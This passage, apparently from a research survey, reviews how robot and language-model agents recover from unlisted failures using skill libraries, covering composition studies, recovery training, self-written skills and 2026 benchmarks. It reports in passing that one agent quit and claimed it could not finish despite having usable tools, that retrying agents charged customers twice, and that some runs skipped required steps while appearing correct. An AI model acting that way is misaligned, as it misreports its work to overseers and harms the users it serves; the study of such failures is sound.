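The planner lets one skill follow another only if the first skill's result has the right type and meets part of the second skill's precondition. If only the type is wrong, the planner can insert a small conversion step. These rules are meant to prevent the software equivalent of a physical hand-off failure.

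SkillOps completed 79.5% of simulated household tasks with a library of 200 skills, 8.8 percentage points more than the best competing method. Adding it to other agents that search for skills raised their success rates by 0.7 to 2.9 points. The competing methods used the same library, so the comparison doesn't show how much the library contributed. A run counted as a success only if its actions exactly matched a reference sequence, so an agent that recovered in a different way would have been counted as failing.

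Contracts could help with rare failures because a planner can look for a skill that produces the missing result, however that skill is described. SkillOps loses some of this advantage by first discarding skills whose text resembles the task too little. In a library built for recovery, the planner could search the contracts by result before comparing wording.

Pruning removes skills that don't help. In *Selm* (2026), an agent for spreadsheet tasks began with five skills. Adding five more left its accuracy on the tasks used for selection at 17.5%. Accuracy rose to 30.0% in the next round, when the system added two skills and marked down four. The model scored 36.4% with the finished library and 30.0% with no skills.

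Pruning a skill library can carry the same risk for recovery as discarding rarely used macros. SkillOps scores a skill partly by the share of recent tasks in which an agent used it successfully, and retires skills with low scores. A skill for a failure that happens once in 1,000 tasks would score close to zero on that measure even if it worked every time. It would be safer to judge such a skill by how often it succeeds when an agent runs it.

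*SkillBrowser* (2026) describes a search tool that returns no skill if every candidate scores too low or lacks a required capability. This prevents an agent from following an irrelevant procedure, which Han and colleagues' results suggest can be worse than having none. But a test that looks for one complete skill may reject two skills that each supply half of what a recovery needs.

### Two skills in one call

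A model that has the right skills still has to combine them. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested this step alone by telling the models which skills to use and in what order. Each skill was a *soft prompt*, a block of 20 learned vectors placed before the model's input. Training changed only these vectors, not the model.

Some of the skills changed strings of digits. One moved the first digit to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swapped neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328. A second group of skills edited the name or the total in a record. The researchers either had the model apply both skills in one call, or had it apply the first skill in one call and passed the output to a second call for the other skill.

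| Model | Digits, one call | Digits, two calls | Records, one call | Records, two calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100.0% | 7.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% | 1.1% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% | 2.0% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100.0% | not tested | not tested |

The 88.2% includes one set of skills in which a skill had failed to train properly. Without that set, the figure is 98.1%. Two calls also use more computation than one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of writing down the intermediate result.

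Training skills next to each other solved the problem only for the versions trained together. On the two smaller Qwen models, median accuracy for these pairs was 98.0% and 95.3%. The researchers replaced one skill in each pair with a separately learned version of the same operation. Every replacement was at least 90% accurate on its own, but median accuracy for the pairs fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. For partner operations absent from training, the median was 0%.

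These were small models with learned vectors, whereas deployed libraries mostly contain text or code. The researchers also wrote the record-editing skills as text documents, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. With both documents in one call, the 7B model came within 10 percentage points of its two-call results for 17 of 29 pairs. One call worked well when the two skills edited different fields, but it did much worse than two calls for all six pairs in which the order of the edits mattered.

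Recovering from a rare failure is likely to require two skills that nobody trained or tested together, and often to require them in a fixed order. It is therefore safer to run each skill in its own call and check the output before starting the next. This should also make the library easier to update, because a new version of a skill only has to produce the right output, without sharing a call with other skills.

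*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) applies a similar idea to longer tasks. Its harness keeps a long document outside the model's input. The main model writes code that splits the work into pieces and sends each piece to a new model call, so each call gets the kind of input the model can already handle.

As a 30-billion-parameter model trained on short tasks in this harness, its scores rose both on those tasks and on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. The same model without the harness improved less. The method also carried over to new subjects when the work could be divided in the same way, for example from ranking texts by writing style to ranking mathematics problems.

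Searching or labelling a document involves repeating similar steps, so a plan for a short document also works for a long one. Recovering from a failure may require a plan with a different structure. The results support dividing a recovery into familiar pieces, but they don't show that a model can work out how to divide the recovery from a new failure.

### Training a model to combine skills

Training can also improve a model's ability to combine skills within one answer. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model to predict what each of several functions does to a string of letters. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its final answer was right. The model learned to combine functions when it practised combinations in this second stage, but not when it practised only single functions. After practising combinations,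 it could solve new ones, including longer ones than it had practised.

The ability also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, provided the model already had the basic skills for it. Training the model to imitate solutions from the same data produced none of these gains.

Later work mostly supports the finding that practice has to include combinations. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models from three families to insert and delete items in data structures. Practising single operations did little to improve accuracy on sequences of them, while practising sequences improved accuracy on sequences and usually maintained or improved it on single operations.

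*Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems into two-part ones and used them for reinforcement learning. Compared with reinforcement learning on the original problems, this raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a result that seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues'. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model on arithmetic problems with three to five linked parts. The training helped a lot if the model had already seen worked examples with two parts, but it didn't help at all if the model had seen only separate problems, even though it had the individual skills.

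The difference may lie in how hard the first combinations were. Reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reward, and a model that starts with long chains may produce almost none. Yuan and colleagues' model could start with chains of two, which are easier to get right by chance. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. On chains of four string functions, reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. Training first on worked examples of combinations brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

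*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning produced new combinations only in models that had learned the separate skills well. Learning them well may not be enough in every subject. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately nearly always failed on problems that needed both. Results were better in programming, where *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that success on unseen combinations rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%.

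For recovery, this suggests training an agent on many short combinations of its skills, starting with pairs, and holding some out for testing. But the string and data-structure tasks state which operations to perform and in what order, so a model that has learned to apply *f* and then *g* reliably may still fail to choose *g* when a lid is stuck.

Countdown is closer to recovery because the model has to find the combination itself. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that what models learned from reinforcement learning on this puzzle carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to unfamiliar forms of expression. The models remained unreliable when most of the calculation was on the right-hand side of the expression, as in 50 − (12 ÷ (3 + 1)). An agent with every skill it needs and practice in combining them can therefore still be weak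 at combinations with a particular structure.

Training on combinations also has a limit. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, success on problems that needed a qualitatively new kind of solution stayed near zero after reinforcement learning. The locked hammer would probably be such a problem for a model that has learned only the original four skills.

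## Adding a skill when no combination works

No order of the four skills will free the locked hammer, so the robot needs a fifth. Learning a skill can take far more computing than planning with existing ones. Each robot recovery skill in this section had a training limit of between half a million and five billion simulated steps. A builder should first check that a skill is missing before training a new one.

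### Telling a missing skill from a bad choice

With a simulator, the builder can save the failed state and try every short sequence of skills from it, ignoring the planner's predicates in case they are wrong. A library of four skills has 340 sequences of up to four steps, and a library of 11 has 1,463 sequences of up to three. If any sequence reaches the goal, the library was sufficient and the fault lies with the selector or its predicates. If none does, a skill may be missing, or the right skill may be unable to start from that state.

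When there are too many sequences to try, the builder can keep the skills fixed and use a stronger selector. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a robot controlled by programs that a language model writes from a fixed set of functions for seeing, planning and moving. In one simulated task, the robot had to put a book under a shelf, but the gap was too low for a hand holding the book upright. With Claude Opus 4.6, the robot carried the book above the cabinet, stalled, and failed in all 50 trials. With Claude Opus 5.5, it knocked the book flat, pushed it under the shelf and succeeded 68% of the time. Both models had the same functions, so a builder who tested only Opus 4.6 could have wrongly concluded that a function was missing.

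A stronger selector can miss solutions too. A person controlling the arm held the book by its top edge, tilted it and slid it in, which none of the four models tried.

When a skill is a text document, the agent may have had the right instructions and ignored them. *Skill Coverage* (2026) describes testing for this by rewriting the skill so that the ignored instructions stand out, then running the same task again. If the agent succeeds, the skill already contained the instructions the agent needed. If it fails again, the cause is still unclear. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports that agents with a useful skill can still fail because of timeouts, missing software or numerical precision. Writing another skill may not fix any of these problems.

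### Training a recovery from the point of failure

In *Recovery Chaining*, Vats, Jha and colleagues (2024) start with a robot that has a fixed sequence of hand-built controllers, such as ones for picking up a box, moving it to a shelf and placing it there. They run the sequence in a simulator and save the state whenever a detector flags a problem, such as a collision. Then they train a recovery policy that starts from these saved states.

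At each step, the policy can make a small movement, such as 2 centimetres in one direction, or hand over to one of the controllers. After a handover, the simulator runs that controller and all the later ones. The reward is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise. The policy therefore learns both how to move and where to rejoin the sequence, and nobody has to work out the controllers' starting sets beforehand.

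Vats and colleagues compared this method, RecoveryChaining, with one that first estimates the starting sets from ordinary runs and then trains the policy to reach them.

| Task | Controllers alone | With estimated starting sets | With RecoveryChaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put bread in a bin | 70% | 76% | 90% |
| Put a box on a shelf | 51% | 56% | 83% |
| Put a box on a cluttered shelf | 38% | 43% | 57% |

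RecoveryChaining removed about two thirds of the failures in the first two tasks and 31% in the third. Estimated starting sets worked less well, partly because they make the policy less likely to try anything unlike an ordinary run. In the shelf task, for example, the designers meant the placing controller to start outside the shelf, but the policy learned to start it from inside as well, where pushing a tilted box against the back wall straightens it. A real arm using a policy trained in simulation recovered in 14 of 15 trials, including 9 of 10 with objects absent from training.

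The method needs a simulator and a reachable state from which the controllers work. Its main limitation for unlisted failures is that the robot runs each recovery skill only when the detector for the failure that prompted it goes off. The skill has no description that would let a planner use it elsewhere.

### Teaching a planner to use the new skill

Li and colleagues designed their system, ReSYNC, to remove this limit. It learns a recovery skill and then learns predicates that tell a planner when the skill applies. One of their examples is a robot whose gripper can't reach a hammer because the drawer is not fully open:

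1. The robot plans and acts until it fails. Each stage of training has ten tasks, which all fail in the same way.
2. The program makes more failures of this kind. It puts the drawer in similar positions around the hammer in new scenes and keeps the scenes in which the plan fails.
3. It trains a recovery skill from these states by reinforcement learning. An attempt counts as a success if the planner can then find a plan that completes the original task. This check is slow, so a classifier trained on the early results later replaces it.
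4. It tries the new skill around other objects and records what happens.
5. It searches for useful predicates. It trains a classifier for each candidate and discards the unreliable ones. From the rest, it repeatedly adds the predicate that most improves planning, judged by whether the planner can reproduce successful sequences and how few alternatives it has to examine.
6. It adds the skill's conditions and effects to the planner's model and moves on to the next stage.

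The fourth step is necessary because the hammer was in the drawer in every original recovery. From those recoveries alone, the program can't determine whether the condition that matters is "the drawer is open" or "the hammer is in an open drawer". Scenes with an open, empty drawer distinguish the two because only the first condition is true in them.

Li and colleagues tested ReSYNC in four simulated domains, with both familiar and new arrangements of objects. In the drawer domain, the robot had practised taking the hammer out of a drawer and was tested on putting it into a closed one. In Icy Transport, a vehicle had practised with ice near the object it was collecting and was tested with ice near the destination. The table gives success rates after the first stage of training.

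| Domain | RecoveryChaining, familiar | RecoveryChaining, new | ReSYNC, familiar | ReSYNC, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered Drawer | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Icy Transport | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Blocked Stacking | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Rearrange | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Both methods had the same recovery skills and failure detectors, so the large gaps on new arrangements come mainly from how each method used the skills. RecoveryChaining used a recovery skill only after a failure, when the robot was often in a state that the skill had never been trained on. ReSYNC's planner could use the skill before anything went wrong. Some of the gap also arose because RecoveryChaining ran its detector after every small movement, and the detector's errors added up in the longer tasks.

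Adding predicates to RecoveryChaining, without the extra scenes from the fourth step, raised its success rate on new arrangements to 0.59 in Cluttered Drawer and 0.44 in Icy Transport. The language model GPT-5.4 did worse at inferring when the skills applied, scoring 0.29 and 0.00 on the same tests. It had one worked example and a single attempt at each plan, and newer models might do better.

Because it reused skills, ReSYNC also needed about 22 times fewer training episodes than a method that learned a new skill for each new failure.

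However, ReSYNC relied heavily on people and its simulator. People supplied the first skills and predicates, and a curriculum of tasks designed to cause particular failures in stages. The simulator could return to any saved state, and ReSYNC used collisions to detect failures and the forces on objects to identify which one was at fault. Li and colleagues have begun to relax this last requirement. In a preliminary test, image-recognition software and GPT-5.6 identified the object at fault in 89 of 100 scenes.

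The new arrangements also introduced no new kind of failure, only familiar kinds of obstacle in different places. As in the original hammer example, the designer still has to anticipate each fault, so a lock would need its own stage of training.

### Skills that language models write for themselves

A language model can write a new skill in seconds, but the skill may not help. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of model and harness on 84 tasks, such as financial analysis and software engineering. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, to 40.6%. The study also tested five of the combinations with skills the model wrote itself before starting, and the average pass rate fell by 1.3 points.

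The models couldn't practise first. Some of their skills were too vague to help, such as advice to process data with a common software package, with no detail about how. On tasks that needed specialist knowledge, the models often didn't detect that they lacked it.

The problem persisted with stronger models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) updated *SkillsBench* with newer models and a revised set of 87 tasks, and found that self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Some models never opened the skills they had written, some spent so much effort writing skills that they had too little left for the task, and some followed instructions that were stated confidently but wrong.

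Later systems make the model try a procedure before relying on it. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OPENSKILL*, also let the model look things up:

1. The model searches documentation, code and other public sources for the knowledge it needs. It also collects facts that can check the result, such as the number of rows in a public dataset.
2. It writes between one and four skills.
3. A separate session of the model writes tests based on the collected facts, without seeing the benchmark's own tests.
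4. The model tries the skills on the task. If a test fails, it decides whether it lacks knowledge or has made a mistake, and either searches again or corrects the skill. It can do this up to three times.

The table compares skills that models wrote with and without practice. The first two rows are averages over the combinations tested with self-written skills, five in the first row and three in the second.

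| Experiment | Practice | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, first version | no | 22.3% | 21.0% | 38.8% |
| SkillsBench, updated version | no | 41.9% | 31.6% | 62.8% |
| Yan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | no | 25.5% | 23.9% | 44.5% |
| Yan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | yes | 25.5% | 43.6% | 44.5% |
| Yan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | no | 25.0% | 32.2% | 44.8% |
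| Yan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | yes | 25.0% | 42.1% | 44.8% |

*Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out that the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions, so scores are comparable only within an experiment. Still, looking things up and practising brought self-written skills close to human-written ones for both models. The effect of unpractised skills is less certain, because they helped GPT-5.2 here but lowered its pass rate by 5.6 points in the first version of SkillsBench.

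Yan and colleagues measured the effects of research and tests separately on a different benchmark, a set of social reasoning puzzles. Opus 4.6 scored 81.6% with no skills and 74.5% with skills it wrote without research or tests. Research alone brought the score to 80.6% and tests alone to 80.8%, both still slightly below the score with no skills. Using both raised it to 82.7%. The score fell to 78.0% when the model could revise its skills up to ten times, probably because the skills became too closely fitted to its own tests, which agreed with the benchmark's tests on only 60.7% of tasks.

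These skills were for the same tasks the model had practised on. ASPIRE, the system that wrote the programs for the book and the shelf, provides better evidence about new tasks. It records what each function in a robot program received and returned, and images from before and after. In one case, a robot could see a radio on a table but couldn't drive up to it. The record showed that the robot kept choosing a destination too close to the table, which the navigation software rejected. The model changed the program to try several directions of approach, and the robot picked up the radio.

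ASPIRE then stored the repair as a skill, along with a description of the failure and when to use the repair. ASPIRE accepts a skill only after a second agent independently repeats the success.

Lu and colleagues tested ASPIRE on long, unfamiliar tasks, using a library of skills built from 90 shorter ones and allowing no debugging or retries. It succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 4% for an earlier system that was allowed to retry. Success rose as the library grew, so the stored skills account for at least part of the gain. Three skills learned in simulation also helped a real robot with a different body. In 20 trials each, its successes rose from 13 to 19 at lifting a can and from 0 to 11 at operating a drawer. It already placed a bowl successfully every time.

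A record of failures is not enough. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) found that skills drawn only from failed runs were consistently the worst, although some tasks benefited from a mixture that was mostly failures. ASPIRE's skills pair each failure with a remedy that worked. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), Chalef, Evans and colleagues report a similar pattern for a commercial service they develop. The service turned a strong model's checked runs into skills, which raised the pass rates of three weaker models by 4.5 to 18.8 points on the same tasks. Most of the gain came on tasks the strong model had solved.

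ASPIRE's skills are mostly advice about using a fixed set of functions. They can help the robot find behaviours that it could already produce, such as knocking over a book, but they can't give it a new sensor or a kind of movement that the functions don't allow. If none of the functions can turn a key, people have to add one that can.

### Damage to what the library could already do

A new skill can make old predicates inaccurate. In the drawer domain, pushing a block away from the hammer may also nudge the drawer into a position missing from the training data of the classifier for "the drawer is open". ReSYNC therefore retrains its old classifiers after each new skill. Li and colleagues tested ReSYNC without this retraining in Blocked Stacking.

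| Tasks after the second stage | Old predicates unchanged | Old predicates retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Second stage, familiar arrangements | 28% | 67% |
| Second stage, new arrangements | 47% | 84% |
| First stage | 76% | 76% |

Without retraining, success on the second-stage tasks was 37 to 39 points lower, but success on the first-stage tasks was the same. Rerunning only the old tests would therefore have missed the problem. It appeared when the old predicates had to work with the new skill, as they often would in an unusual recovery.

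*Skill++* reduces confusion between new and old skills in a library of text skills by rewriting each new skill's name and description before adding it, without changing the old ones. Stating how the new skill differs from similar ones cut this confusion by 27 points, and a clearer name cut it by 14.5. Listing when not to use the skill mainly helped with generic skills that crowded out useful ones.

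Average scores can hide such damage. Suppose one new skill fixes 10 tasks out of 100 and breaks none, while another fixes 25 and breaks 15. Both raise the pass rate by 10 percentage points. *The Regression Tax* (2026) recommends reporting gains and losses separately for this reason. Even the human-written skills in the updated SkillsBench lowered performance on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because they prescribed one elaborate procedure without specifying when a simpler one would do.

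### Failures that leave no time to learn

Learning after a failure is useful only if the agent can still complete the task or will get another chance. RecoveryChaining assumes that its detector stops the robot before the failure becomes irreversible. In Li and colleagues' experiments with a real arm, stopping at the point of failure was sometimes too late. The robot had learned to free a toy block from the corner of a box after failing to pick it up. In a new task, the block's position made a later insertion fail, and by then the recovery skill could no longer fix the problem. ReSYNC's planner moved the block beforehand, which it could do only because the robot had already learned about trapped blocks in training.

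Practising on the real machine may also be too risky. If learning a skill takes ten failures and each has a 5% chance of causing permanent damage, the robot has only a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% chance of avoiding permanent damage. A simulator removes the danger and can produce some failures that nobody listed. For example, its physics can make a gripper hit the wall of a bin even if nobody thought of that collision. But it won't produce a locked hammer unless someone has modelled a lock.

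*HarnessPAI* (2026) describes a robot system that keeps its program fixed during an attempt and turns failures into skills only between attempts. ASPIRE's real robot learned in a similar way while solving a Rubik's Cube. The first attempt ended after almost 51 minutes with the cube unsolved, but the next two succeeded. The average time per completed turn fell from about 17 minutes in the first attempt to 3 in the last. The robot could keep practising because a failed turn did no lasting harm and a person reset the scene between attempts. This isn't possible when a failure can't be undone, such as when a robot drops a glass.

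For tasks like that, the library needs skills that stop a situation from getting worse, such as letting go gently or shutting off a motor. These can give a person time to help when the robot can't complete the task itself.

### Whether a growing library is still finite

A growing library is still a skill library, since it contains a finite number of skills at any moment. But the claim that a finite library can handle unlisted failures means that the skills it has before a failure are enough. If the agent had to learn another skill first, it didn't recover by recombination.

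Learning the skill is also a kind of search. RecoveryChaining's policy tries movements until it finds some that let the robot complete the task, as a planner does, but in smaller steps and over many more attempts. A growing library therefore still needs goal-directed search, but it can move much of that search into training, where people can inspect a new skill before the agent uses it.

The fair way to measure a skill library's coverage is to freeze the library and test what it can do. In *SkillEvoReg* (2026), agents learned skills on 50 tasks and then attempted 50 more with the library fixed. Limiting the number and length of skills led to overall performance across five subject areas that was about as good as or better than with unrestricted growth, so the number of skills is a poor guide to coverage.

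A builder can also record how often the agent needs a new skill. If that rate falls near zero and stays there, a finite set of skills may be enough for that setting. The rate may never settle, because tasks, tools and models keep changing and old skills go out of date, as *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) notes.

Some systems limit the library's size. The one in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) permanently removes harmful skills and retires those that the model no longer needs. If the model later loses the ability to do a task without a retired skill, the system can write the skill again, but the agent may have to fail again to trigger this.

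## Testing whether the library covers failures nobody listed

A frozen library can recover from every failure in a test and still be unable to recover from the next one, if the test failures all resemble those its builders had in mind. A coverage claim therefore also needs to include how much the test failures differed from the ones the builders had in mind, and how often failures that differ even more are likely to occur.

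### Four grades of novelty

| What is new | Example with the hammer | What recovery needs |
|---|---|---|
| The arrangement | The hammer is in a different drawer, which is closed | Each skill works in the new place |
| The combination | The drawer is closed and the hand is full, but the robot has practised with only one fault at a time | The fixes don't block or undo one another |
| The kind of fault | A lock holds the hammer down | The library happens to contain a fix, and the selector finds it |
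| The dynamics (what the robot's actions do) | The gripper has weakened, so *open* no longer pulls the drawer out far enough | Enough skills still work, and the selector finds out which |

*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) describes a finer scale from a US defence research programme, with eight levels ranging from single objects to whole environments.

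The four grades are not in order of difficulty. The six-legged robots recovered when losing a leg changed their dynamics, but no ordering of the four original skills frees a locked hammer. Each grade needs something different from the library, so a builder has to test each one separately. ReSYNC's "new" tests, for example, covered only new arrangements.

### Why success at one grade doesn't carry over

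In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a recovery method called MedGuard on language-model agents that read and update patient records in a test system. MedGuard sits between the agent and its tools. It rereads suspicious results, and when an update times out, it compares the records from before and after to decide whether the update went through. The researchers built it for six classes of fault and then changed the faults in several ways.

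| Faults in the test | Result with MedGuard |
|---|---|
| The six classes, with new patients | Success rose by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points in nine model configurations |
| Repeated or combined faults | Success rose for three of four models |
| A temporary error, moved to the operation the agent needed | Success fell by 2.75 points for GPT-OSS-20B |
| A completed update that stays hidden for a while | 0 of 60 successes for each of four models |
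| Another program changing the records at the same time | GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 60 of 120 runs, up from 3 |

The gains in the first row count only tasks the same model could do when nothing went wrong. MedGuard handled most of the new combinations but failed completely when an update was hidden, probably because it treats a missing record as evidence that the update failed. Moving a familiar error to a different point turned a gain into a small loss, so a rule that works elsewhere can fail even when only the arrangement is new.

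Agents without such a rule also recover more often from familiar errors. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors that agents made while using websites and desktop software. After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that task, but only 47.5% of other types. Experience with the first error may not explain the whole gap, because some types may be harder to recover from. Kaynar and colleagues found that the type of fault explained 1.6 times as much of the variation in invented results as the choice of model did.

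Training on known faults can make an agent worse at new ones. *VerifyMAS* (2026) tested how well models identify which error occurred in a group of agents, which involves diagnosis but not recovery. It trained models on ten types of failure and held out four. An untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.6 out of 100 at naming the held-out types, and ordinary training on the other ten lowered its score to 12.9. The drop isn't inevitable, because a method that checks written descriptions of possible errors against the evidence scored 40.1 after training.

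### How often a new kind of failure will turn up

Good–Turing estimation can use a log of past failures to estimate how often the agent will meet kinds of failure that are not in the log. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method for codebreaking in the Second World War. Biologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a species they haven't recorded, and *STADS* (2018) applied the idea to software testing.

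The estimate is

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (failures logged).

If a log has 500 failures and 25 of them were the only one of their kind, the chance is about 25/500 = 5%.

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain why this works. If we take one failure out of the log and treat it as the next to occur, it is new only if no other failure in the log is of the same kind. That is true of only those 25 failures, so repeating this for each of the 500 gives a new kind 5% of the time.

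A 5% chance that a failure is of a kind not in the log adds up over a long task. If a task has 40 independent setbacks, the chance of meeting at least one such kind is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%. If the agent recovers from every known kind and from 70% of new kinds, each setback has a 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5% chance of ending the task, and 1 − 0.985⁴⁰ ≈ 45% of tasks fail.

| New kinds recovered | Coverage | Tasks with 40 setbacks that fail |
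|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 87% |
| 70% | 98.5% | 45% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 18% |
| 99% | 99.95% | 2% |

The table assumes that the agent always recovers from known kinds of failure. If it fails to recover from 1% of those as well, the share of tasks that fail rises from 45% to 63%. Even 98.5% coverage is too low for a task this long.

The calculation also assumes that one unrecovered setback ruins the task. Duan and colleagues' results fit this assumption fairly well. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Harder tasks may also produce errors that are harder to fix, which would widen the gap.

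### What the estimate assumes

The logged failures have to be independent. If a robot has a sticky wheel all morning, the log will contain many copies of one failure and few kinds that appear only once, so the estimate will be too low. Pananjady and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each entry usually repeats the one before. When each entry has only a 5% chance of being drawn afresh and the number of possible kinds is large enough, the estimate averages 5% or less, although at least 75% of fresh draws would be new. Their remedy is to ignore the entries near a failure in the log when checking whether its kind appears elsewhere.

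The builder also has to decide what counts as one kind of failure. "Drawer won't open" could be one kind, or a separate kind for each drawer and each cause. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows how much this choice matters. In its data from wearable motion sensors, describing the same recordings in more detail raised the number of distinct states from 14 to 78 and increased the share of the data in rarely seen states. For a skill library, it makes sense to put two failures in the same kind if the same sequence of skills fixes both. The builder should settle the definition before the test, because broader kinds make the estimate look better.

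Checking the estimate repeatedly causes a subtler problem. A builder who recalculates it every day and stops testing when it first drops below a target will often stop on a lucky day. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give an upper limit that stays valid however often the builder looks. It works like a bet. Suppose the builder wants to show that fewer than 10% of sessions will contain a new kind of failure:

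1. An imaginary gambler starts with $1.
2. After each session without a new kind of failure, the gambler's money grows by 10%. After a session with one, it shrinks to a tenth.
3. If the true chance is 10%, this is a fair game, since 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If the chance is higher, the gambler loses on average. Either way, the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20.
4. If the gambler does reach $20, the builder can therefore be 95% confident that the chance is below 10%.

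This takes 32 sessions in a row with no new failures. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points, because early sessions usually turn up many new failures.

Li, Hays and colleagues sorted the failures in 5,001 real sessions with coding agents into 538 kinds. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. That is a weak guarantee for recovery. At most 21% of the sessions contained a failure, so new kinds could still account for about half of all failures.

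### When the environment changes or an adversary chooses

A builder can correct for a known change in the mix of tasks. If kitchen tasks are 20% of the test but will be 60% of the real work, each new failure in a kitchen should count three times and each one elsewhere should count half. This correction can't help with a task that never appears in the test, because there are no observations to weight. Li, Hays and colleagues, who use this correction, call the problem "hopeless" if the chance of a new failure can change arbitrarily from one session to the next, because past sessions then provide no information about the next one.

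Coverage is an average, so it is meaningless when an adversary chooses the failures, because someone who knows the library can always cause the one kind it can't handle. The relevant figure is then the lowest recovery rate for any failure the adversary can cause. For the original hammer library, that rate is zero if the adversary has a lock.

### What the 2026 benchmarks measured

Several benchmarks published in 2026 measure how well language-model agents recover. None of the three below compares the same agent with and without a skill library, but their designs show what such a comparison would need.

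*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures recovery separately from ordinary competence. Each agent does the same business task twice from the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault, and the recovery score counts only tasks it completed in the normal run. In the main fault, a payment or other change goes through but the confirmation gets lost. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs and recovered in 46.7% of the matching runs with a fault. Agents that simply retried carried out an action twice in 53.3% of runs, for example by charging a customer again.

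Two stronger models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did worse when they simply retried, recovering in about 21% and 22% of cases. Their results also depended heavily on when the fault occurred. The table gives recovery rates on four of the tasks.

| When the fault struck | Retry | Check first, then retry |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change began | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
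| After the change, with the confirmation lost | 43% | 75% |

When the fault occurred partway through, checking first completely solved one of the four tasks and never solved the other three. In one of those three, an interrupted operation had left a lock file that blocked any further changes. The agent could inspect the situation, but its recovery method had no step for removing the file, a gap like the one in the locked hammer example.

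The most effective remedy for lost confirmations was to change the servers rather than the agent. When Sah and colleagues made every server recognise and ignore repeated requests, recovery rose from 33% to 97%. *UndoBench* mainly tests known, standard faults in new tasks. It uses one fault per run, so it doesn't test combinations of faults.

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tests whether advice helps an agent recover. Agents working in a real installation of GitLab, a system for managing software projects, had to read files, create one issue, write a report and check the result. When an agent was about to stop too early, it received either a list of unfinished steps with advice or a neutral reminder that it could take another turn. Software then inspected the files and issues as well as the agent's account of them.

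Over 1,944 planned runs, advice lowered the success rate by 8.3 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, left it unchanged for GPT-4.1 mini and raised it by 1.1 points for GPT-4.1. The last two results are inconclusive because some data are missing. In all 20 cases where GPT-4o mini succeeded with the reminder but failed with the advice, GitLab had temporarily limited the agent's requests. The agent still had six tools, but it used none of them and reported that it couldn't finish. The advice included an instruction to report any step that "remains blocked", which may be why the agent gave up.

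Inspecting only the final state would have missed failures in 318 runs, where the files and issues were correct but the agent had skipped a required step, such as reading the sources, or had given its final answer in the wrong form.

A revised version of the advice worked better. With it, GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 runs, compared with 142 for the reminder. Two stronger models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, already completed essentially every recoverable case without advice. In an earlier comparison on temporary request limits, one automatic retry and the reminder each succeeded in 46 of 48 runs, so a simple stored rule was enough for that fault. Every task also belongs to one of three familiar families of incident, so the tests cover known faults in new arrangements.

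Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, tested an unusual kind of changed dynamics, in which the selector is damaged. They flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight of the language model and left the damage in place for the whole task. The study covers 6,814 runs on 218 tasks, including undamaged runs for comparison.

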